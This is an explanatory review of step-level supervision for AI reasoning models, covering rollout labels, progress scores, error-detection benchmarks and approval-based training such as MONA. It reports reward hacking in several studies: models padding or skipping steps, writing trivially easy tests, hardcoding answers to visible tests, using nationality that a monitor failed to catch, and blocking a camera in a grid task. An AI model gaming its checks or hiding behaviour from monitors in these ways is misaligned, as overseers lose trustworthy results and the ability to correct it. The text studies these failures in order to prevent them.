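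That verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof correct every time. If each reading independently had a 30% chance of catching a given flaw, at least one of the eight would catch it 94% of the time. But the verifier would also reject some valid proofs. If each reading independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would reject about a third of them.

However, repeated readings by one model aren't independent, and human labels can show how much that matters. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) used 600 human annotations to calibrate a similar rule of eight votes. People accepted 91.3% of the proofs that had passed unanimously and found substantive errors in 7.5% of them. They accepted 68.4% of the proofs with a single dissenting vote. Unanimity is therefore a useful signal, but more votes from the same model may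 not find the errors that all eight missed.

Researchers also need human labels to check the automatic graders that other projects rely on. *QED-Nano* (2026) used 438 human-graded solutions to test automatic graders for training a small proof-writing model. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts separately marked 48 solutions from 0 to 7, then settled their disagreements, to provide a standard for judging model graders. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test for step scorers, people spent more than 500 hours labeling the steps of proofs by leading models.

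People are also marking agents' steps. *SeekJudge* (2026) includes a human verdict on each of about 5,000 steps that agents took while operating a computer. Only about 500 were errors. A judge that approved everything would be right 90% of the time, so *SeekJudge* measures how well judges find the bad steps.

Some researchers ask people for reasons as well as marks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that judges replies earns part of its reward when the main arguments in its critique match those in a person's. In tests on two small models, this consistently worked better than rewarding the verdict alone. The method addresses a problem DeepSeek also found in its verifier, which could give a correct score with invented reasons.

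## Step scores computed from rollouts, and how they are tested

A program that can check final answers can also label steps without human readers. It has a model finish the solution from a given step several times and counts how often the answer is right. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human annotators with this method, which adapts the rollouts used in game-playing programs to mathematics. The paper defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer, whereas Lightman and colleagues' annotators had mostly judged whether the step was valid. Much of the later disagreement about rollout labels comes from this difference.

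### Counting correct completions

Wang and colleagues call the model that finishes the solutions the completer. It writes N continuations from the step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The results can become a label in two ways:

soft label = correct completions / N

hard label = 1 if at least one completion is correct, and 0 otherwise

If 3 of 8 completions are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The soft label estimates the step's action value, with the completer as the continuation policy. Eight completions give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.17 in this case. The hard label records only whether at least one completion was correct.

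Either label can disagree with a person who checks the step itself. The completer may recover from a wrong step, by noticing the mistake or by making another one that cancels it. It may also fail to finish from a sound step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. Suppose it recovers from a certain mistake in 10% of attempts and finishes from a certain sound step in 5%. The hard labels then go wrong this often:

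| Completions | Wrong step labelled good | Sound step labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 4% |

Sampling more completions reduces one error but increases the other. Soft labels don't solve the problem, because the wrong step would still score higher on average (0.10) than the sound one (0.05).

Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps from school mathematics problems that they marked by hand. With four completions per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more completions, and they suspect this was because wrong steps were getting good labels. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as completions increased, but scorers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well. Larger completers gave better labels, as one would expect if many of the errors come from correct steps from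 which a weak model can't finish the solution.

The labels were good enough to train a useful step scorer. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, majority voting chose the right answer for 39.4% of the problems, a scorer trained on outcomes for 40.4%, and the step scorer for 44.5%. The step scorer also beat one trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset. However, Wang and colleagues had about four times as much data, and their labels covered solutions by models similar to the ones they tested, whereas PRM800K covers solutions by a version of GPT-4.

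Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller model directly on the step scores. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when it was trained on scores from an outcome-trained scorer. But the step scorer was worse than a majority vote at choosing among the improved model's solutions (41.1% against 42.3%). They think the original scorer was too weak to supervise the stronger model.

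### Scoring progress under a separate prover

An action value gives a step credit for everything that came before it. If a solution is almost finished, restating the last line still gets a high score. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score the change instead:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

This is the step's advantage under whichever policy finishes the solutions, which they call the prover.

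The difference matters when a search program can keep only some of its unfinished solutions. Suppose a bad step lowers one solution's chance of success from 60% to 55%, and a good step raises another's from 30% to 50%. A program that keeps the solution with the highest action value keeps the first, despite its bad step. Setlur and colleagues instead add a multiple of the progress under the prover to the action value for the learner. If the learner and prover are the same policy and the multiple is 1, the first solution scores 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the second scores 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70.

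In reinforcement learning, however, using the learner as its own prover adds nothing, because standard methods already compute the learner's own advantages from outcomes. A much stronger prover is no better. It can solve the problem after a clever step or a pointless one, so the progress for nearly every step is about zero. A very weak prover fails after either kind of step, so the progress is again about zero.

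Setlur and colleagues made stronger provers by letting a model try K times and counting a success if any attempt was right. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For two steps from which a single attempt succeeds 10% and 30% of the time, the prover's chances are:

| Attempts, K | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
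|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With four attempts, the prover separates the steps twice as clearly as the original model does, but with 32 it hardly separates them at all. In searches with a 2-billion-parameter model, Setlur and colleagues likewise found that best-of-4 worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

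A prover can also separate steps clearly but rank them in the wrong order for the learner. In the SAFE and SACRIFICE game, SACRIFICE has an advantage of +3 under a prover that continues as well as possible, but −1 under a learner that continues weakly. Following the prover's ranking would lower this learner's score until its later play improved. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for provers whose advantages distinguish the learner's steps without conflicting too strongly with the learner's own advantages.

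Such a prover can be weaker than the learner. A 9-billion-parameter prover guided the search for a 27-billion-parameter model better than the larger model itself did. In experiments on MATH, searching with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome-trained scorer to pick among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 6% over the outcome reward alone and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

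When they added the prover's action value to the reward instead of its advantage, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The prover could still solve the problem after this step, so the step earned a positive score even though it achieved nothing. Its advantage would have been about zero.

### Whether learning needs step labels at all

If outcomes contain the same information as step labels, paying for the labels may be a waste. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies this possibility for a learner with a fixed collection of past runs. It assumes that each step has a true reward but that the data record only the total for each run. The learner searches for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then can use these estimates with any method designed for step rewards.

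Totals provide information about what each step was worth, even though an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another, because runs often pass through the same situation. Suppose the estimates overrate the first half of a run by 1 point and underrate the second half by 1. Other runs reach the same midpoint by different first halves, and their estimated totals will be wrong unless the estimates overrate those halves by 1 too. If they do, the errors cancel for every combination of a first and a second half, including those that aren't in the data.

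The main theorem says that, with high probability, the error in the estimated return of any policy π is at most a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs, and |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. The bound fails with probability at most δ. The important quantity is C, which measures how well the data cover the policy π. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often π takes an action in a situation to how often the policy that produced the data took it there.

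For example, suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the action taken doesn't affect the next situation. The data policy chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. The new policy takes that action twice as often as the data policy, so C is 2. For whole runs, the ratio is 2^20, or about a million, because random choices produce the new policy's complete run only about once in a million tries. A straightforward analysis of outcome supervision depends on this much larger ratio. Jia and colleagues proved that C is enough, as it is for step rewards, so outcome supervision needs more data only by a factor that grows as a power of H. That factor may still be large in practice, since by their bound a task twice as long needs eight times as many runs for the same accuracy.

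The theorem still holds for language models, but it usually guarantees little for either kind of supervision. A model's situation normally includes all the text so far, so runs with different beginnings never reach the same situation. C then becomes as large as the ratio for whole runs, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge for models treated token by token. The theorem also covers only data already collected, and it concerns how many runs a learner needs rather than how easily a particular training method learns from them. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels work better in experiments, the training methods are the likely reason.

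Another of their results supports scoring progress. The policy with the highest sum of advantages is also best for the original task, no matter which policy supplied the advantages. By the performance difference lemma, a policy's sum equals its return minus the return of the policy that supplied the advantages. That second return is fixed, so subtracting it can't change which policy is best.

Sums of action values have no such guarantee. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, a player first goes to B or C, for no reward, and then takes a good or a bad action. At B, the good action gives a reward of 1 and the bad action gives 0. At C, the rewards are 2/3 and 1/2. The scores come from a policy that goes to B and would take the bad action in either place.

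| Route | True reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then the good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C, then the good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The action values favour C because they count its half point twice, once when the player goes there and again when the player collects it, while the advantages count it only once. But a myopic learner goes to C with either kind of score, because advantages and action values rank the actions the same way in any one situation, and a player who will take the bad action next really is better off at C. Progress scores therefore make it safe to add up step scores, but they don't give a myopic learner any more foresight than the prover has.

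### Finding errors and picking answers

Setlur and colleagues judged their scores by how many problems a model solved. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether scorers can find mistakes. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution correct. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts out of at most five agreed, and discarded about 30%.

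Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on school problems, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the two harder sets. Rollout labels count a completion as a success if its answer is right, even if some of its steps are wrong, so labeling errors should be more common on hard problems.

A scorer's grade on the test is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the first error and the share of sound solutions it accepts. A scorer that accepts everything gets 0. One that finds the first error in 4% of faulty solutions and accepts 95% of sound ones gets only 7.7 out of 100, although a plain average would be about 50.

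In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team used this test to compare sources of labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from rollouts, from a larger model asked to judge each step, and from people. They also measured how often each scorer picked a solution with the right answer from eight.

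| Source of labels | Training examples | Right answers picked | Error-finding score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three labeling methods rank in exactly the opposite order for picking answers and for finding errors. The differences in picking answers are small, and a majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. The differences are much larger in finding errors, where human labels gave the best result with less than a third of the data.

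The scorer trained on rollouts was the best of the three at finding errors in school problems, but on the hardest set it found the first error in 12.1% of faulty solutions and accepted 54.4% of sound ones. The figures for the scorer trained on human labels were 29.8% and 86.3%. A completer that often fails on hard problems would produce this pattern, because its failures cause sound steps to be labeled as wrong.

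Picking answers is a poor test of error detection because it gives full marks to a right answer even when the reasoning is faulty. A scorer that detects the fault and rejects the solution may even lose marks. Zhang and colleagues found that, in solutions of this kind, a scorer trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. They also found that several published scorers gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution's rating depends on its lowest step score, ratings from such a scorer mostly reflect the answer.

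The comparison favours human labels somewhat, because both *ProcessBench* and PRM800K use human judgments of whether steps are valid, while rollout labels estimate whether a model will succeed. A trainer who only wants more right answers from the same model may reasonably prefer the rollout estimate, but it does not measure whether the reasoning is valid.

The two automatic methods work better together. Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples in which rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. A scorer trained on the remaining 40% or so of the data found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels worked better than soft ones. The best rule was to call a step wrong only if all eight completions failed, and requiring more than one success made the results worse. Trained on a larger collection filtered in the same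 way, their 7-billion-parameter scorer reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 from human labels alone. It also picked right answers 67.6% of the time, finally beating the majority vote.

General models could already do better at finding errors. In Zheng and colleagues' tests from late 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 at finding the first wrong step, with no special training for the task. It could reason about each step before judging it, while a typical step scorer gives a number immediately.

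Good step labels still matter for small scorers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a scorer trained on pseudo-labels instead of real step annotations had a very low F1 on *ProcessBench*. The paper's own method did better than ordinary training on step labels, but Zhang and colleagues' scorer did best overall. Its labels came from rollouts and a model judge, so large-scale step supervision needn't come from people.

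Judging a solution also involves more than finding the first error. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRMBench, which labels steps by type of error, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A model introduces the errors and people verify them. Another test, MR-Ben, covers reasoning in seven fields, including medicine, biology and computer code.

### Training on the scores: sums and minimums

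A scorer that finds most errors can still be a bad source of rewards. A model trained to maximise the sum of its step scores can raise the total by adding unnecessary steps. Reward hacking was one of DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on step scorers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summing the step scores is the main cause of reward hacking.

They trained a step scorer on PRM800K and used it to train three models with up to 7 billion parameters. One example solution had three steps of thinking about the problem, followed by six steps of solving it, some of them wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. These sums were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the thinking steps and negative for all six solving steps. Training therefore made thinking steps more likely and solving steps less likely, and the model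 learned to think about problems without solving them.

Their remedy is to credit each step with the lowest score from that point on, up to and including the worst step. Steps after the worst one get nothing. For a solution with four steps, the two methods give:

| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Minimum-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
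| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Ten more steps at the start, each scoring 0.9, would add 9 points to the total but leave the minimum at −0.7. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smoother version of the minimum. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r / T), which is larger for low scores, then add up the results as usual. As T approaches zero, only the worst step counts. In the example with nine steps, this weighting made every step less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong one.

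When the step scores were summed, training collapsed almost immediately. When the minimum score was used instead, the models reasoned about as well as models trained on checked final answers, and needed 30% as many training steps. The best model combined step scores with 10% checked answers and averaged 53.3% across five mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek's claim that a learned scorer "inevitably" leads to reward hacking therefore looks too strong, at least for models of this size, if it means that training must fail.

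The models still exploited the scorer, some by writing only one step or none. Removing a step can never lower the minimum step score, so very short answers are an obvious loophole. Cheng and colleagues changed how they calculated the average used for comparison to discourage one-step answers. Training also collapsed within five updates when the answer checker accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions as correct.

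Minimums and progress scores both stop a model from raising its reward by padding its work, but they suit different labels. The minimum works with correctness labels because one invalid step can ruin a proof. If the scores recorded immediate gains, the minimum would be a poor rule for SACRIFICE, which loses a point before gaining ten. Progress scores can handle such a step if the prover can continue successfully from there.

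### Agents whose results come late

Rollout labels take much more computation for agents than for mathematics. In a software-repair run of 64 turns, sampling eight completions from every turn would take about as much computation as 250 full runs, or about 25 million tokens if each run uses 100,000. A program also has to restore the exact state of the files or website before each completion, which isn't possible once a web agent has placed a real order.

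Many projects therefore have a model judge the steps directly. *Marathoner* (2026) describes three kinds of scorer: models trained to give each step a number, models that write a critique before giving a score, and methods that check the run against an explicit list of criteria.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, use criteria to predict a coding agent's final reward from the first part of its run. Their method summarises experience from related past tasks and uses the summary to write criteria for the current task and the stage the agent has reached. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by choosing among eight runs. The share of problems solved was 4.2 percentage points higher than with the best alternative for one model and 2.0 points higher for another. With the first model, the method matched the best alternative using 15.3%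 as many tokens.

The predictions also helped in training. Yao and colleagues' method did 1.9 percentage points better than TMax, a comparison method that ran every attempt to the end, and used 52.7% fewer tokens across the agent and the judge. This is good evidence that the early parts of a coding run help predict how it will end. But an average gain doesn't rule out that predictions learned from past tasks could underrate unusual approaches whose benefits appear only later, as professional players underrated Move 37.

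In mathematics, a general model could find errors better than specialised scorers. Tool use seems to be harder to judge. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests step scorers on runs from several tool-using tasks and finds that larger and more capable models do better but still need specialised training. One likely reason is that the scorer has to know how a particular tool behaves, which it can't work out from the step alone.

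Some long tasks have parts that a program can check, so a trainer doesn't need a prediction. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) covers tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. An agent can fail such a task after finishing most of its parts, and with a single pass-or-fail result it would get the same score as an agent that achieved nothing. Repeated checks show whether an agent is still making progress, has stalled or has undone earlier work. A trainer who turns these checks into rewards has to heed Sutton and Barto's warning about subgoals, because an agent rewarded once for each check it passes may collect the easy ones and neglect the task. Taking back the reward when a passed check later fails at least stops the agent from earning it repeatedly.

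Every label computed from outcomes also depends on the final check being right. For coding agents, that check is usually a set of tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads a data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

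If an agent writes code that recognises a visible test and returns the expected answer, every completion from that step may pass, which would give the step a perfect label. More rollouts can't correct this error. A person who read the code before the tests ran could have given it a low rating.

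## Training on approval without feedback from outcomes

Some safety researchers want to keep outcomes out of the ratings. An overseer, who may have a lot of help, judges how useful each step looks, and the learner trains only on that judgement. The overseer is not shown the results of a step, because the learner may have arranged them to get a good score.

### Approval-directed agents

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed such a system in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes it using a human overseer, Hugh, and a program, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. TAMER chooses actions in much the same way, but Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so he can oversee many programs without watching any of them.

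Christiano contrasted this with a program that pursues a goal. If its designers get the goal slightly wrong, the program has a reason to hide the mistake so that people don't correct it. But if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur merely works carelessly, which people would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of actions that concealed the problem. Arbital's *Act based agents* adds that a program needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of it killing them. Ratings that are poor in most respects could therefore still rule out the worst actions.

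The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano suggested several ways to raise this limit. Hugh could spend far longer on a decision than would be practical if he had to make it himself, and he could use assistants and powerful computers. He could rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program examines next, and many good small decisions might together produce much stronger play than his own. One approval-directed program could also help him oversee a more capable successor. Christiano also allowed Hugh to use hindsight, which later versions of the idea restrict.

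Hugh's ratings also need to reflect how much is at stake when Arthur is unsure what Hugh knows. If Arthur knows what the ratings will be, their order is enough. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the detour and −100 for a crossing that ends in a collapse, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. This is below the detour's 0.9, so Arthur takes the detour.

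Christiano thought that Arthur wouldn't try to influence Hugh's ratings. Suppose Hugh would rate action X at 0.5 and action Y at 0.6, but taking X makes him raise all his ratings by 0.2. A learner trained on the ratings it receives gets 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, so it learns to take X. Arthur instead compares Hugh's ratings of both actions either before the increase (0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y) or after it (0.7 and 0.8), and chooses Y in both cases. This requires Hugh to sometimes rate actions that Arthur didn't take.

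Christiano worried mainly that such a program might need an extremely capable overseer to be as useful as a goal-directed one, that it might not learn what approval means from examples alone, and that it might develop goals internally. He thought the last problem was probably the most important, since a program might start pursuing its own goals in order to predict Hugh's ratings well.

### Ngo and Shah on who has to look ahead

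In 2020, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated whether this kind of training was worth the trouble. Ngo's first objection was that it moves the hardest part of the work to the overseer. When an assistant sends an email, for example, the overseer has to decide immediately whether it was a good one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer can give the email a score of zero, wait for the reply, and then reward or penalise the assistant. The training method passes the credit back to the email. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction. AlphaGo's designers only had to specify who had won. Ngo thought that having to understand the merit of each move first would have delayed the program by years or decades.

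Ngo also argued that an overseer good enough to be useful would bring the dangers back. Suppose a program writes a novel one paragraph at a time, aiming for a bestseller, and the finished book would contain propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer has in effect read the propaganda and may be swayed into rating the opening more highly. Ratings based on rougher predictions would avoid this, but Ngo doubted that they could train a capable program. For example, an overseer has to predict a rocket's design in great detail to approve particular nuts and bolts months before anyone assembles it.

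Shah accepted that foresight ratings are a handicap when a trainer can specify the right outcome reward. He and Ngo also agreed that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce a program that thinks myopically. If the ratings reflect long-term consequences, a program may have to work out those consequences to predict the ratings, and it can use the same ability to make long-term plans.

Shah's argument was that a small mistake in approval is much less likely than a small mistake in a reward to make a catastrophic plan score best. A slightly wrong reward can favor such a plan because more resources and less human interference help with almost any goal. With approval, the overseer would also have to approve of the steps that lead to the catastrophe. Shah's example was a program that had learned to go round in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game. A person rating its actions wouldn't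 have approved of the circling.

Ngo replied that a person who noticed the circling could also penalise it through the reward. Shah largely agreed, but thought people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards, and cited the COACH experiments. Knox and Stone's work gives his view some support, since they found that trainers' ratings often lead to endless loops when a robot adds them up.

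Shah also expected overseers to have help. In iterated amplification, people and copies of an AI model divide a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. In debate, two models argue before a judge. Both methods are meant to make the overseer more capable than the learner, so that the overseer can recognise a good new idea it didn't think of. Ngo considered amplification important, but didn't see why its results should go into approval ratings instead of rewards for an ordinary far-sighted learner.

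They also discussed hindsight ratings, where the overseer watches the whole run before rating any of its steps. This makes the overseer's job easier, but if the first ten steps mislead the overseer about how well things turned out, all ten will get high ratings. Ngo found this compromise interesting but thought it was more open to manipulation.

By the end, Shah and Ngo agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can rate an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah thought they often can, because people act mostly on habits and rules of thumb, but conceded that an overseer less intelligent than the learner would probably have to judge by consequences. The answer seems to depend on the task, since marking algebra fits Shah's view and judging a chess sacrifice fits Ngo's.

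### Turning approval into reward

Ngo supported his argument with a formula that converts any approval score M into a reward R:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the situation after action a, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Nothing is subtracted for the last action, so its reward equals its approval. A far-sighted learner that maximises R has the same best policy as a myopic learner that maximises M.

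In the SAFE and SACRIFICE game, an overseer who expects best play afterwards gives SAFE 3 and SACRIFICE 9. The best next action gets 1 after SAFE and 10 after SACRIFICE. With γ = 1, the conversion gives:

| First move | Approval | Best approval at the next step | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 3 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| SACRIFICE | 9 | 10 | 9 − 10 = −1 |

These are the game's original rewards. Ngo concluded that if the best policy under a reward is dangerous, it is also the best policy for a myopic learner trained on the matching approval scores. Shah replied that converting approval scores into rewards only makes the problem harder, because the overseer has already worked out how much credit each step deserves, and a learner trained on the converted rewards would have to work it out again.

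Ngo noted that the equivalence holds only if the learner can't interfere with the scoring. Suppose that after SAFE, the learner can tamper with the final score and get 100 instead of 1. The trainer doesn't know this and has already set the converted rewards. A far-sighted learner now gets 2 + 100 = 102 by starting with SAFE, compared with 9 for SACRIFICE, so it learns to play SAFE and then tamper. A myopic learner still compares 3 with 9 and plays SACRIFICE. It would tamper if it ended up in the position after SAFE, but its training gives it no reason to go there.

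Ngo doubted that this difference would matter much in practice. He expected tampering to be too difficult for a program to discover by accident during training, and he thought a program that tampered deliberately would already have dangerous intentions. He was less confident about manipulation of people, which a program could learn gradually.

### MONA: myopic optimisation, far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, turned the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) and tested it. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. An example is playing SAFE to tamper with the score afterwards. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward by itself, as when an assistant flatters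 a user.

A MONA learner chooses each action to maximise only:

immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward" and contrast it with "foresight-via-optimization", in which the training method passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Within that limit, the overseer can study the action at length, commission research on it or ask the learner to explain it, although allowing explanations makes single-step hacking more likely.

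They also proved that a learner has an incentive to control anything its action affects that in turn affects a score used in training. Under ordinary training, this includes every later situation and reward, while under MONA it includes only the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval. The theorem shows that MONA doesn't reward a learner for preparing to hack over several steps, but not that the learner will never do so. The learner still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

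MONA can in principle produce a strong policy. If the approval equals the value of the next situation under the best policy, the learner finds that policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the learner does at least as well as the expert, because training on this approval amounts to one round of policy improvement.

### Writing tests, judging loans and blocking a camera

Farquhar and colleagues used three tasks designed to make multi-step hacking possible. In the first two, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, took two steps per task. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores for each step and differed only in whether the second step's score could influence training on the first step.

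In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not asked to check whether they covered the problem. The code's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed, and the score for writing tests had only a tenth of the weight. The model could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but too easy. For instance, if the problem is to count the items in a list and every test uses an empty list, a program that always returns zero will pass.

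Suppose thorough tests get a quality score of 0.95 and easy ones 0.90, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. With the quality score weighted by 0.1, ordinary training gives a total reward of 0.095 + 0.6 = 0.695 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the first step on the weighted quality score alone, which is 0.095 for thorough tests and 0.09 for easy ones, so it favours thorough tests.

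The results followed this pattern in ten training runs per method. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and got high scores, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. The MONA-trained model scored lower in training but did better on those tests, so a developer who looked only at training scores would have chosen the worse model.

This success depended partly on the grader. David Lindner, a co-author, discussed the experiment with Filan in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025). If the grader had scored only correctness, easy tests would have earned as much as thorough ones, and MONA would not have favoured either. Lindner thinks the grader probably favoured more comprehensive tests, although nobody had told it to. The team didn't test a grader that measured correctness alone. Lindner argues that a human overseer would have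 the same useful bias, because a set of nearly identical tests looks strange even to someone who can't say exactly what is wrong.

In the second task, the model summarised invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. The designers wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. But they had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

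Ordinary training produced scores above this limit, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. To check the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, which showed that nationality was affecting its decisions even though the monitor hadn't detected this in the summaries. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

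The third task took place on a simulated four-by-four grid, with a limit of 50 steps. The learner gained 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. If the learner first blocked the camera's view with a box, it could put two boxes in the hole. The point for the second box outweighed the penalty for even 50 steps, so this trick raised the score whenever it fit within the limit. The one-step MONA learner didn't learn the trick, but learners with longer optimisation horizons did.

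### Noisy approval and longer horizons

In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the approval by adding random noise to exact values for a policy that solves the task as intended. The one-step learner behaved as intended when the approval was accurate. As the noise increased, it failed more often, and the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with heavy noise, there was a horizon at which the agent usually solved the task without blocking the camera.

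Without approval, the learner needed a longer horizon to solve the task. It still hacked less than a learner with very noisy approval, presumably because the noise sometimes favoured steps toward the hack.

As a compromise, a learner can use a horizon between one step and the whole task, counting real rewards for a fixed number of steps and then adding the overseer's approval for whatever comes later. This requires less foresight from the overseer but allows hacks that fit within those steps. A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small problem in which a learner with a one-step horizon earns 91 points and one with a two-step horizon earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

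In the grid, the researchers could see which horizons led to hacking. But MONA is meant for real tasks where designers can't detect hacking, so they would have to choose the horizon without this information.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with approval computed from a rollout. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score of that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but multi-step hacking returned, and changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. Although the learner no longer got credit for its own later step, it got credit for influencing the frozen model's decision.

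They therefore rank six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| 1. The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| 2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the learner continues, without seeing what it does | Misses benefits that the overseer can't foresee |
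| 3. A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the estimate | The predictor may expect a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| 4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The learner may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| 5. The learner finishes the task in a simulator | Much the same incentives as ordinary training, except for hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
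| 6. The learner finishes the task in reality, and the overseer assigns credit from the result | The same as ordinary training |

The ranking is based on reasoning about incentives, and the rollout experiment tested only one part of it. The first method is stricter because its continuation policy is always the overseer's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, and they used it for the programming and loan tasks.

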